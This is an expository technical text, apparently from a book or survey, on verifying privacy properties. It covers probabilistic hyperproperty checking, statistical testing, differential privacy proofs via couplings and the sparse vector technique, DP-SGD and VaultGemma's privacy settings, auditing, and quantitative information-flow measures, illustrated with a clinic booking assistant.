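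The linear fragment of DTL avoids such thresholds. It can require only that two conditional probabilities are equal or that a probability is 1, and it conditions only on finite histories. This is enough to express Gray's definition and perfect secrecy in encryption. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula.

The algorithm has to cover infinitely many histories. For each history, it represents what is known about the chain's current state as a vector with one number per state. Each further step multiplies this vector by a matrix. Gray's equation involves two vectors, one for each side. Cross-multiplying removes the fractions and makes the equation linear in the products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. The algorithm starts with the space of products that satisfy the equation now, then repeatedly removes those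 that would violate it after one more step. Each round either lowers the dimension of the space or leaves the space unchanged, and the algorithm can stop when the space is unchanged.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. For Gray's formula and a chain of 1,000 states, the proof uses a space with two billion dimensions. Carelli and Finkbeiner report no implementation.

In the qualitative fragment, conditional probabilities may only be compared with 0 or 1, but a formula may condition on entire executions. "Probability above 0" replaces "there is a path" and "probability 1" replaces "for all paths", which makes the fragment a probabilistic relative of HyperCTL*. The clinic's formula belongs to it if we replace 0.4 with 0. The decision procedure needs two further conditions:

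- Every state of the chain must have its own combination of propositions, so that a full observation reveals the state.
- Any part of the execution that the formula fixes in full must develop independently of the rest. Requests that follow a script meet this condition, but those of a colleague who reacts to the replies do not.

The worst-case cost is a tower of exponentials that grows with the nesting of the formula, as for HyperCTL*.

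### Checking by sampling

Nobody can list all the states of a large language model as a Markov chain. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can compare those for the next token exactly, for one history, by giving the model the same conversation with each diagnosis. For a property of whole replies, or when the provider hides the probabilities, the tester has to estimate them by running the assistant many times and counting the outcomes.

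Statistical model checking turns these counts into a verdict with a known error rate. Wang and colleagues use a sequential test, which decides after each run whether to continue. To test whether a probability is above $p$, the tester first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$ and assumes that the true value is at most $p-\varepsilon$ or at least $p+\varepsilon$. After $N$ runs, $T$ of which had the property, the test computes

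$$T\ln\frac{p+\varepsilon}{p-\varepsilon}+(N-T)\ln\frac{1-p-\varepsilon}{1-p+\varepsilon}.$$

This number is positive if $p+\varepsilon$ explains the results better and negative if $p-\varepsilon$ does. For error rates of 1 per cent, the test stops when the number goes above $\ln 99\approx4.6$ or below $-4.6$. Wang and colleagues extend the method to comparisons between several probabilities.

They tried it on four security problems, including timing leaks in encryption and a protocol for anonymous payments. With 100 runs per task, the measured accuracy matched the 1 per cent error rates in all but one case. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) develops a Bayesian alternative.

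If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two hypotheses are the same, so the number stays at zero and the test never stops. Sampling therefore cannot establish exact equality, so Wang and colleagues require only that the probabilities differ by at most a small tolerance. Some tolerance is also realistic for language models, because changing the diagnosis in a model's context usually shifts the token probabilities slightly. But a fixed tolerance is too loose for rare replies. With a tolerance of 0.01, the assistant could give one diabetes patient in 100 a reply that nobody else gets, and that reply would identify the patient with certainty. Differential privacy avoids this by bounding the ratio of the probabilities.

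### How many samples separate probabilities 0.01 apart

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the chance of a 40-minute slot is the same for both diagnoses or higher by 0.01 for patients with diabetes, and both chances are near one half. After $N$ replies with each diagnosis, the difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/N}$. The natural cutoff is 0.005, halfway between the two hypotheses. For error rates of 1 per cent, the cutoff must lie 2.326 standard errors from each of them:

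$$0.005=2.326\sqrt{0.5/N}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\approx108{,}000$$

The tester therefore needs about 216,000 replies in total. A sequential test needs fewer on average, about 45,000 per diagnosis if the true difference is exactly 0 or 0.01. The number of replies grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 0.001 takes 100 times as many.

A given difference in probability is easier to detect when the reply is rare. If a reply never occurs with one diagnosis and has probability 0.01 with the other, 459 runs with the second diagnosis give a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

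A colleague who sees one slot learns little from a difference of 0.01. If both diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, the colleague's best guess at the diagnosis is right 50.5 per cent of the time. But a colleague who repeats the request for the same patient 100,000 times has about as much evidence as the tester. A tolerance therefore protects the patient only if the clinic also limits the number of requests.

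The test covers only the output feature that the tester chose, so it could miss an assistant that offers both groups the same slots but apologises slightly more often to patients with diabetes. Testing more features helps, but 1,000 separate tests, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce about ten false alarms for an assistant that leaks nothing. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the provider doesn't update the model partway through.

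Random sampling can also miss rare requests. If one session in a million contains a phrase that makes the assistant disclose the diagnosis, 108,000 random sessions have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

Gray's definition is even harder to test because it applies to every history separately. After ten slots of 20 or 40 minutes, there are 1,024 possible output histories. If they are equally likely, collecting 108,000 sessions with one particular history takes about 110 million sessions per diagnosis. With a language model, the tester can avoid running the extra sessions by placing the chosen history in the model's context, but still has to decide which histories to try.

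## Differential privacy as a relation between two runs

Differential privacy mainly bounds the ratio between the output probabilities of two runs, rather than their difference. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed it in 2006 for statistics about databases, and developers now also use it when training machine-learning models.

### The definition

Suppose the clinic publishes statistics about its patients. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one patient's record. A randomized algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, in the form that Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) use in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, if for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of outputs

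$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

Under differential privacy, changing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Because this compares two runs of the same algorithm, *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) calls it a "quantitative 2-safety property". It is quantitative because it relates the output distributions of the two runs, so no single pair of outputs can violate it.

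If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions must be equal, as in probabilistic noninterference. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the output could not depend on the data and would be useless as a statistic. If $\varepsilon$ is positive and $\delta=0$, the bound for datasets that differ in $k$ records is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is small for one patient but large for a thousand.

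The allowance $\delta$ should be far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records the clinic holds. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* that an algorithm may release the entire database with probability $\delta$ and still satisfy the definition. An algorithm that always publishes one of the clinic's records, chosen at random, satisfies it with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$.

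### Randomized response

Suppose the clinic wants to know how many patients have diabetes without learning any one patient's diagnosis. Each patient privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

A patient with diabetes answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and "no" with probability 1/4, and these probabilities are reversed for a patient without diabetes. The largest ratio between the two patients' probabilities of giving the same answer is 3, so randomized response satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx1.10$ and $\delta=0$. If someone thought a patient had a 10 per cent chance of having diabetes, hearing the answer could raise that estimate to at most 25 per cent, because the odds would go from 1:9 to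 3:9.

The clinic can still estimate the share of patients who have diabetes. If that share is $p$, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4+p/2$. With 300 "yes" answers from 1,000 patients, the estimate of $p$ is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

If patients told the truth 99 times in 100 instead, $\varepsilon$ would rise to $\ln 99\approx4.6$.

### Couplings and a logic for them

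For longer programs, computing the probability of every output soon becomes unmanageable. A coupling avoids this by letting a proof compare the two runs step by step. It is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes, one from each run, that preserves each run's own distribution. The pairing exists only in the proof, so whoever writes the proof can choose any pairing that helps.

Suppose the booking assistant tosses a fair coin. Patients with diabetes get a 40-minute slot if it lands heads, and everyone else gets one if it lands tails. If we pair each toss in one run with the opposite toss in the other, each coin is still fair and the two replies always agree, so the slot has the same distribution whether or not the patient has diabetes.

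Proving differential privacy requires an approximate coupling, which consists of two joint distributions over the same allowed pairs, one for each run. For randomized response, the allowed pairs are (yes, yes) and (no, no). Their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4 in the distribution for the patient with diabetes, and 1/4 and 3/4 in the distribution for the patient without diabetes. Corresponding probabilities differ by a factor of at most 3, so the coupling adds $\ln 3$ to the privacy bound $\varepsilon$. A prover can then treat the two answers as equal in the rest of the proof.

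Barthe and several co-authors built a program logic on this idea, called apRHL (approximate probabilistic relational Hoare logic). Its statements, or judgments, have the form

$$\vdash c_1\sim_{\langle\varepsilon,\delta\rangle}c_2:\ \Phi\Rightarrow\Psi.$$

The judgment means that if programs $c_1$ and $c_2$ start from values related by $\Phi$, their results have an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximate coupling in which every pair satisfies $\Psi$. It is equivalent to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy when $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same program, $\Phi$ requires neighbouring datasets, and $\Psi$ requires equal outputs.

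Two rules do most of the work:

- The Laplace rule covers programs that add random noise to a number. The noise $\nu$ is an integer with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|\nu|}$, so shifting it by one changes its probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. If the numbers before noise are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the proof may align the draws so that the noisy results are equal, at a cost of $\varepsilon\,|v_1-v_2|$.
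- The sequence rule joins two steps. If one step leads from $\Phi$ to $\Psi'$ and the next from $\Psi'$ to $\Psi$, the whole program leads from $\Phi$ to $\Psi$, and the costs add up. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) notes that this generalizes the standard composition theorem of differential privacy, because $\Psi'$ can be a relation other than equality.

### A proof from start to finish

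Suppose the clinic publishes two counts and uses the first to choose the second. Here `noisy` adds Laplace noise with parameter 0.5:

```
x = noisy(number of patients with diabetes)
if x > 100: y = noisy(number of patients over 65)
else:       y = noisy(number of patients under 18)
return x, y
```

The claim is that this program satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two runs.

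1. The runs start from neighbouring datasets, so any count differs between them by at most 1.
2. By the Laplace rule, $x_1=x_2$ at a cost of at most 0.5.
3. Since $x_1=x_2$, both runs take the same branch and ask the same second question. This costs nothing.
4. The answers to that question differ by at most 1, so the Laplace rule gives $y_1=y_2$ for another 0.5.
5. By the sequence rule, $(x_1,y_1)=(x_2,y_2)$ at a total cost of 1.

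The equation $x_1=x_2$ means that any given value of `x` is at most $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times as likely in one run as in the other, and the privacy loss of 0.5 accounts for that factor. Two real runs can still print different numbers.

*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* shows how to turn this proof into an ordinary safety check. The method uses self-composition, combining two copies of the program into one that simulates both runs without any random choices. Wherever the original draws Laplace noise, the combined program picks an arbitrary value, gives it to both copies and adds $\varepsilon\,|v_1-v_2|$ to a counter that tracks the privacy budget used. If the outputs always agree and the counter never exceeds the claimed $\varepsilon$, the original program is private. Yavuz (2026) applies the method to the specification language TLA+ in *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+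 via Self-Products*.

### The sparse vector technique

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 questions, such as the number of flu cases on each day, and wants to know only which is the first to exceed a threshold. An algorithm called Above Threshold finds it, with `noise(a)` for Laplace noise with parameter `a`:

```
T = threshold + noise(ε/2)
for each question i:
    S = answer to question i + noise(ε/4)
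    if S >= T: return i
```

If the proof aligns every noisy answer, each question adds $\varepsilon/4$ to the privacy bound, so 1,000 questions give a bound of 250 when $\varepsilon=1$. But the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ however many questions there are. Barthe and colleagues write that they had long believed coupling methods could not handle proofs of this kind.

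They succeeded with two changes. First, they proved the bound separately for each possible output $i$, by showing that if the first run returns $i$, so does the second. Second, they used couplings that keep two noisy values a fixed distance apart instead of making them equal.

- For the threshold, the proof sets $T_2=T_1+1$. The threshold itself is the same in both runs, so this shifts the noise by 1 and costs $\varepsilon/2$.
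- For every question before $i$, both runs use the same noise, which costs nothing. The true answers differ by at most 1, so if $S_1<T_1$, then $S_2\le S_1+1<T_1+1=T_2$. The second run therefore doesn't stop early.
- For question $i$, the proof sets $S_2=S_1+1$. The true answers may differ by 1 in the opposite direction, so the noise shifts by up to 2, at a cost of $2\times\varepsilon/4=\varepsilon/2$. If $S_1\ge T_1$, then $S_2\ge T_2$, and the second run also returns $i$.

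The total is $\varepsilon$. The sparse vector technique extends the algorithm to report up to $c$ questions above the threshold, and several researchers got the extension wrong. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, analysed six versions and found that only their own and one from a 2014 textbook satisfied the claimed guarantee. The other four fail as follows:

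| Faulty design | Actual guarantee | Why the coupling proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the noisy answer $S$ | no finite $\varepsilon$ | equal outputs need $S_1=S_2$, but the proof has set $S_2=S_1+1$ |
| Doesn't increase the answer noise with $c$ | $(1+6c)\,\varepsilon/4$ | each "above" answer costs another $1.5\,\varepsilon$ |
| Has no limit on "above" answers | no finite $\varepsilon$ | the total cost has no limit |
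| Has no such limit and no noise on answers | no finite $\varepsilon$ | there is no answer noise to shift |

The version that publishes $S$ comes from Aaron Roth's 2011 lecture notes. According to Lyu and colleagues, the proof in the notes omits the condition that $S$ exceeded the noisy threshold. Publishing $S$ reveals that the noisy threshold lies below it, so "below" answers then add to the privacy loss. Drawing fresh noise for the published number repairs the algorithm, with a total privacy loss of $2\varepsilon$ in Barthe and colleagues' version. *LightDP* (2016), which presents a tool for automating such proofs, verifies a repaired version with almost no work beyond the proof for the basic algorithm.

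The design whose noise doesn't grow with $c$ was meant for finding items that often occur together, with $c$ between 50 and 400. At $c=50$, the general formula gives a bound of about $75\,\varepsilon$. The bound for the simple counts used in that application is lower, but still about $38\,\varepsilon$.

The published proofs for the two designs without a limit bound the "below" and "above" answers separately and then multiply the bounds. A proof can shift the threshold up by 1 to handle "below" answers alone, or down by 1 to handle "above" answers alone. It can't do both, because the algorithm draws the threshold noise only once.

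Lyu and colleagues give a two-question counterexample for the design without answer noise. The threshold is 0, and the true answers are 0 and 1 in one dataset and 1 and 0 in its neighbour. The first dataset produces the output "below, above" whenever the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. The neighbour could produce it only if the noisy threshold were both above 1 and at most 0, which is impossible, so anyone who sees this output can rule out the neighbour.

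Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had already argued that such designs satisfy no finite $\varepsilon$, but their proof contained a subtle error. Lyu and colleagues found it after noticing that the same argument would also refute the correct algorithm.

### DP-SGD compares two training runs

When a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the output is the model's weights, and the definition compares two training runs on neighbouring datasets. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights using gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. One unusual example can have a large gradient and therefore a large effect. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits this effect in each update:

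1. It picks a random batch that includes each example with the same small probability.
2. It computes a gradient for each example separately and clips it, which means shrinking it to length $C$ if it is longer.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and updates the weights. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.

The privacy proof has the same structure as the proof for the two counts. Both runs start from equal weights. If one run lacks an example that the other has, the sums differ by at most $C$. The proof aligns the noise so that the updated weights are equal again, adds the resulting privacy loss to the total, and repeats this for the next update.

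Gaussian noise gives no finite $\varepsilon$ with $\delta=0$, because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities has no upper limit. Researchers therefore often use Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of powers of this ratio. Sato (2026) sets out the formulas in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*. For any order $\alpha>1$, one update in which every example takes part costs $\rho=\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$. These costs add up over updates, and a total of $\rho$ implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy with

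$$\varepsilon=\rho+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

With $\sigma=5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a single update gives $\varepsilon\approx0.98$ (at $\alpha=25$). A hundred updates give 11.6 (at $\alpha=3.4$), whereas adding up each update's $\varepsilon$ would give 98. Choosing batches at random lowers $\varepsilon$ further, because most updates then don't use the example in question.

### VaultGemma

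VaultGemma is an openly released language model with one billion parameters, which Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Guarantee | $\varepsilon\le2.0$, $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
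| Updates | 100,000 |

In the comparison run, one sequence contributes no gradient. Including that sequence's gradient can make any outcome of training at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely, apart from $\delta$.

The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences if training draws on all of them. Each sequence then has roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch, and is used about four times over the whole training run. On the same assumption, $\delta$ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences, so the reported $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone would not exclude an algorithm that publishes one training sequence at random. DP-SGD doesn't fail this abruptly, because the same run also satisfies the definition with a smaller $\delta$ and a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$. But a reader can't work out how much larger from the reported pair alone.

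The unit of privacy matters more in practice. A document can enter the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a text that fits in one sequence and occurs seven times, chaining the bound gives $\varepsilon=14$, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. A long document spans several sequences, and facts about one person may occur in thousands of documents. The guarantee therefore provides little protection for widely repeated information.

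It also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy, or anything the model receives after pretraining. If the clinic ran its booking assistant on VaultGemma, the assistant could still repeat a diagnosis from the patient's file, because the file is in the prompt, not the training data.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scores 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0 for the larger GPT-2 model from 2019. Sinha and colleagues estimate that VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

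### What proof assistants have checked

The errors in the sparse vector literature are a good reason to check privacy proofs by computer. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), the CertiPriv library brought approximate relational Hoare logic to the Rocq proof assistant, and later work verified the sparse vector technique in another tool, EasyCrypt. Recent projects cover more of what a working system needs.

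SampCert, a library by de Medeiros and colleagues, verifies the code that generates the noise, with more than 12,000 lines of proof in the Lean proof assistant. Most privacy proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers usually round to floating-point numbers. Rounding can make a particular noisy result possible from a count of 103 but not from 104, so anyone who sees that result can rule out 104. SampCert avoids this by drawing whole-number Laplace and Gaussian noise with exact arithmetic. Amazon Web Services uses its algorithms. Users still have to trust the translation from Lean into the code that runs, and the computer's source of random bits.

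In *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*, Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) verify the software around the noise. Their coupling logic for Rocq, Clutch-DP, treats the privacy budget as a resource that a program can use, store or pass on. With it they verified an interactive sparse vector algorithm, a filter that blocks queries once the budget runs out, and a cache that repeats an old noisy answer without using more of the budget. The proofs cover programs in a small research language, whereas libraries such as OpenDP use Python and Rust. Their software package includes OCaml versions, but they claim no formal connection between these and the verified programs.

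Sato's draft comes closest to model training. It formalizes Rényi differential privacy in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and includes what he calls a "rough evaluation" of gradient descent with Gaussian noise and random batches. The noise is an ideal continuous Gaussian, so the result does not automatically extend to floating-point code.

Sinha and colleagues report no machine-checked proof for VaultGemma's training code. The code clips gradients in parallel on 2,048 chips, adds noise separately to each of 64 partial sums per update, and pads or truncates batches to a fixed size. A mistake in any of these steps could invalidate the privacy guarantee without visibly affecting training. For example, the composition argument requires fresh noise in every update, but a model would still learn if a programming error reused noise.

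### Auditing

An audit tests a privacy claim from the outside. Suppose an auditor trains some models with a particular sentence in the data and others without it, and then applies a test that tries to tell them apart (a form of membership inference). Let $p$ be the probability that the test reports the sentence when it was in the data, and $q$ the probability when it was not. The definition requires $p\le e^\varepsilon q+\delta$, so when $p>\delta$ and $q>0$,

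$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{p-\delta}{q}.$$

If the test reports the sentence in 80 per cent of the models trained with it and 5 per cent of the others, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 16\approx2.8$, ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error, which would refute a claim of $\varepsilon=2$. If the rates are 30 and 10 per cent, the lower bound is only 1.1. That is consistent with $\varepsilon=2$, but also with $\varepsilon=50$, because a better test or a more unusual sentence might separate the models more clearly. An audit can therefore give only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, and an upper bound has to come from a proof.

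The number of training runs also limits the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that an audit can establish. Suppose the auditor trains 100 models with the sentence and 100 without, and the test is right every time. At 95 per cent confidence, the test's underlying true positive and false positive rates could still be as close as 0.964 and 0.036, so the audit shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.3. Even 200 training runs are infeasible for a large language model.

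Testing works well for short programs, which can be run many times quickly. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) and *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) both report tests of their tools on correct and incorrect sparse vector programs. The 2020 tool rejected all four incorrect versions and accepted both correct ones, but its acceptance does not prove that a program is differentially private. *SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Zikelic, 2026) automates the formal refutation of privacy claims.

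Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training excerpts and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected none, although every non-private Gemma model showed some. This is useful evidence against verbatim copying, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, because the test doesn't compare the model with one trained without the excerpts.

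Audits can also help identify which part of DP-SGD provides the protection. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes four models, including VaultGemma, in three ways: without protection, with clipping alone, and with clipping and noise. Clipping alone satisfies no finite $\varepsilon$ with $\delta$ near zero, because no noise is added to hide a changed gradient, but it may still defeat a particular test.

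## Measuring how much a model leaks

A useful system usually has to reveal something about its secrets. A password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else, and a booking assistant that gives longer appointments to patients who need them reveals something about their health. Both violate noninterference, as does a program that prints the whole secret. Small leaks also add up, and *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) notes that an attacker who can make enough attempts will eventually learn everything. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a system reveals, so that engineers can tell a tolerable leak from a serious one.

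### Channels and vulnerability

A channel is a table that gives the probability $C(x,y)$ of each output $y$ for each secret $x$. Suppose the booking assistant has this channel for a fixed request:

| Diagnosis | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No diabetes | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The prior $\pi$ gives the probability of each secret before the attacker sees any output. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring the threat by vulnerability, which is the probability that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before and after the attacker sees the output, it is

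$$V(\pi)=\max_x \pi(x),\qquad V(\pi,C)=\sum_y\max_x\, \pi(x)\,C(x,y).$$

Min-entropy leakage is $\log_2$ of the factor by which seeing the model's output raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, so one bit means that the chance has doubled. If half the patients have diabetes, the colleague's chance of guessing right rises from 0.5 to 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, and the leakage is $\log_2 1.7\approx0.77$ bits.

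If only one patient in ten has diabetes, the leakage is zero. Without seeing the slot, the colleague guesses "no diabetes" and is right 90 per cent of the time. A 40-minute slot raises the probability of diabetes from 10 to 33 per cent, but "no diabetes" is still the better guess, so the overall success rate stays at 90 per cent. Measuring leakage by the success of a single guess misses this change in probability.

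g-leakage covers such cases by letting the analyst say what the attacker wants. A gain function $g(w,x)$ gives the value of taking action $w$ when the secret is $x$, and the best expected gain replaces the chance of a correct guess:

$$V_g(\pi)=\max_w\sum_x\pi(x)\,g(w,x),\qquad V_g(\pi,C)=\sum_y\max_w\sum_x\pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,g(w,x).$$

Suppose an insurer gains 5 for correctly identifying a patient with diabetes and 1 for correctly identifying a patient without it. If one patient in ten has diabetes, the slot raises the insurer's expected gain from 0.9 to 1.17, which is a leakage of 0.38 bits.

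Capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage for any prior. It equals

$$\log_2\sum_y\max_x C(x,y),$$

and a uniform prior always attains it. For the assistant it is $\log_2(0.8+0.9)\approx0.77$ bits. Capacity also limits g-leakage for every gain function without negative values. To see why, let $m_y$ be the largest entry in the column for output $y$. Replacing each $C(x,y)$ by $m_y$ can only increase the attacker's gain, and the total is then $\sum_y m_y$ times the gain without any output. So an engineer who knows neither the prior nor the attacker's goal can still bound the factor by which the output helps.

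### A classifier with ten labels

Suppose a deterministic classifier processes a confidential record, one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, and returns one of ten labels. An attacker who sees the label can base a single guess on it, so the chance of guessing the record correctly rises from 1/1000 to at most 10/1000. One query therefore leaks at most $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits.

A deterministic system with equally likely secrets leaks $\log_2$ of the number of outputs that occur, however unevenly the secrets are spread over them. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 records to ten labels. If each label covers 100 records, an attacker who sees the label always has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the record. If nine records have a label each and the other 991 share the tenth, the attacker usually learns almost nothing but occasionally identifies the record with certainty, and the average chance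 is still 1 in 100.

Repeating the same query gives the same label, so the attacker learns nothing new. But if the attacker can vary a public part of the input while the record stays fixed, $q$ queries can produce up to $10^q$ different sequences of labels, so three well-chosen queries could identify the record.

How fast leakage grows depends on the queries. Smith compares testing whether a secret number equals a guess with testing whether it is larger. A single test of either kind leaks at most one bit. After ten equality tests on 1,000 possible numbers, the attacker can distinguish only 11 cases and guesses right 1.1 per cent of the time. Ten size comparisons can identify the number, because each can halve the remaining range. This works only if the attacker chooses each comparison after seeing the last answer, since ten thresholds fixed in advance distinguish only 11 cases. *Quantitative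 Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* studies the difference between adaptive and fixed queries for a broad class of leakage measures.

Repeating the same query to a randomized system can reveal more information. Suppose both diagnoses are equally likely, and the chance of a 40-minute slot is 0.51 with diabetes and 0.50 without. One reply then leaks 0.014 bits. After 10,000 independent replies about the same patient, the colleague can guess the diagnosis correctly about 84 per cent of the time, which is a leakage of 0.75 bits.

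Many classifiers return a confidence score for every label. If all 1,000 records produce different scores, one query leaks all $\log_2 1000\approx9.97$ bits. Rounding the scores may help but guarantees little, because ten scores that sum to 1 can form 92,378 different combinations even with one decimal place each. The engineer still has to count how many of these combinations the 1,000 records actually produce.

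### Two programs that Shannon entropy ranks misleadingly

Before Smith's paper, researchers mostly used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty as $\sum_x\pi(x)\log_2(1/\pi(x))$. Shannon leakage is the average drop in this uncertainty once the attacker sees the output. Smith compared programs A and B below, shown here with a uniformly random 64-bit secret. He used program C to test his own measure.

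```
A: if the secret is a multiple of 8, output it; otherwise output 1
B: output the last 9 bits of the secret
C: output all but the last 3 bits of the secret
```

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |
| B | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in $2^{55}$ |
| C | 61 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |

Measured by Shannon entropy, B leaks more than A, although A reveals the whole secret in one run out of eight and B leaves 55 bits unknown. This is because Shannon entropy averages over all runs, and A reveals very little in the other seven.

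Min-entropy ranks A and B sensibly but rates A and C the same. Smith notes that C is worse if the attacker gets several guesses, since eight are always enough. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because its output shows the attacker when a guess is safe. Gain functions can model both situations. With eight guesses allowed, C leaks 61 bits and A leaks 58. If a right guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and the attacker may decline to guess, the attacker's expected gain is 1/8 from A and 0 from C.

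Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, compute several measures for a program that checks one password guess and a program that prints the password, with four equally likely passwords:

| Measure | What it is for | Password check | Print password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | attackers who narrow the secret down with questions like "is it in this set?" | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
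| Guessing entropy | average number of guesses saved | 0.75 guesses | 1.5 guesses |
| Min-entropy leakage | attackers with one try | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Leakage of one run | what a particular output revealed | 2 bits if the guess is right, 0.42 if wrong | 2 bits |

The last measure is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed output. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (Chu, Hashimoto and Seki, 2019) argues for measuring single runs because an average can hide a few runs that leak a lot.

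### "At most n bits" as a k-safety requirement

For a deterministic system, the capacity is $\log_2$ of the largest number of different outputs that one public input can produce as the secret varies. The HyperLTL formula for a cap of $n$ bits therefore forbids $2^n+1$ traces with the same public input and pairwise different outputs. Any such set of traces violates the cap regardless of what other traces the system has, so the requirement is $k$-safety with $k=2^n+1$. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that no smaller $k$ works. When $n=0$, the requirement is noninterference and $k=2$.

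To check whether the ten-label classifier leaks at most 3 bits, a tool runs nine copies on nine secrets and the same public input, and asserts that at least two labels agree. If the classifier can return nine different labels for that input, some choice of secrets makes the assertion fail. Those nine runs prove that the classifier leaks more than 3 bits, so a tester can establish a large leak by finding examples.

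The number of copies grows exponentially with the cap, from 9 for a 3-bit cap to over a million for a 20-bit cap. Yasuoka and Terauchi therefore think the reduction is unlikely to give a practical method.

For programs with Boolean variables and no loops, checking noninterference is coNP-complete. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* shows that checking any fixed cap on min-entropy leakage is also coNP-complete if these programs have no public inputs. If the cap is part of the problem's input, the problem is PP-hard. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a Boolean formula, which requires a kind of counting, and researchers believe that PP is strictly harder than coNP. For Boolean programs with loops, checking a cap on min-entropy leakage is PSPACE-complete.

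A cap on Shannon leakage is not $k$-safety for any $k$, even when the cap is fixed. Suppose a tester sees 1,000 secrets produce 1,000 different outputs. If a million other secrets all produce one common output, the program's Shannon leakage under a uniform prior is only about 0.02 bits. When the number of possible secrets has no limit, any finite set of traces could come from a program that stays under the cap, so the cap is hyperliveness. Public inputs cause a similar problem for min-entropy leakage under a uniform prior, because the average over inputs can be low even when one input leaks a lot. Capacity avoids this problem by taking the worst public input.

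### Model counting and neural networks

Model counting computes leakage without running many copies. A model, in this sense, is an assignment of values that satisfies a logical formula. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) describes the procedure for programs in the language C:

1. A tool translates the program into a Boolean formula that relates its inputs to its outputs.
2. The analyst adds the output that an attacker observed.
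3. A counter finds how many inputs satisfy the formula, which is the number of secrets that could have produced this output.

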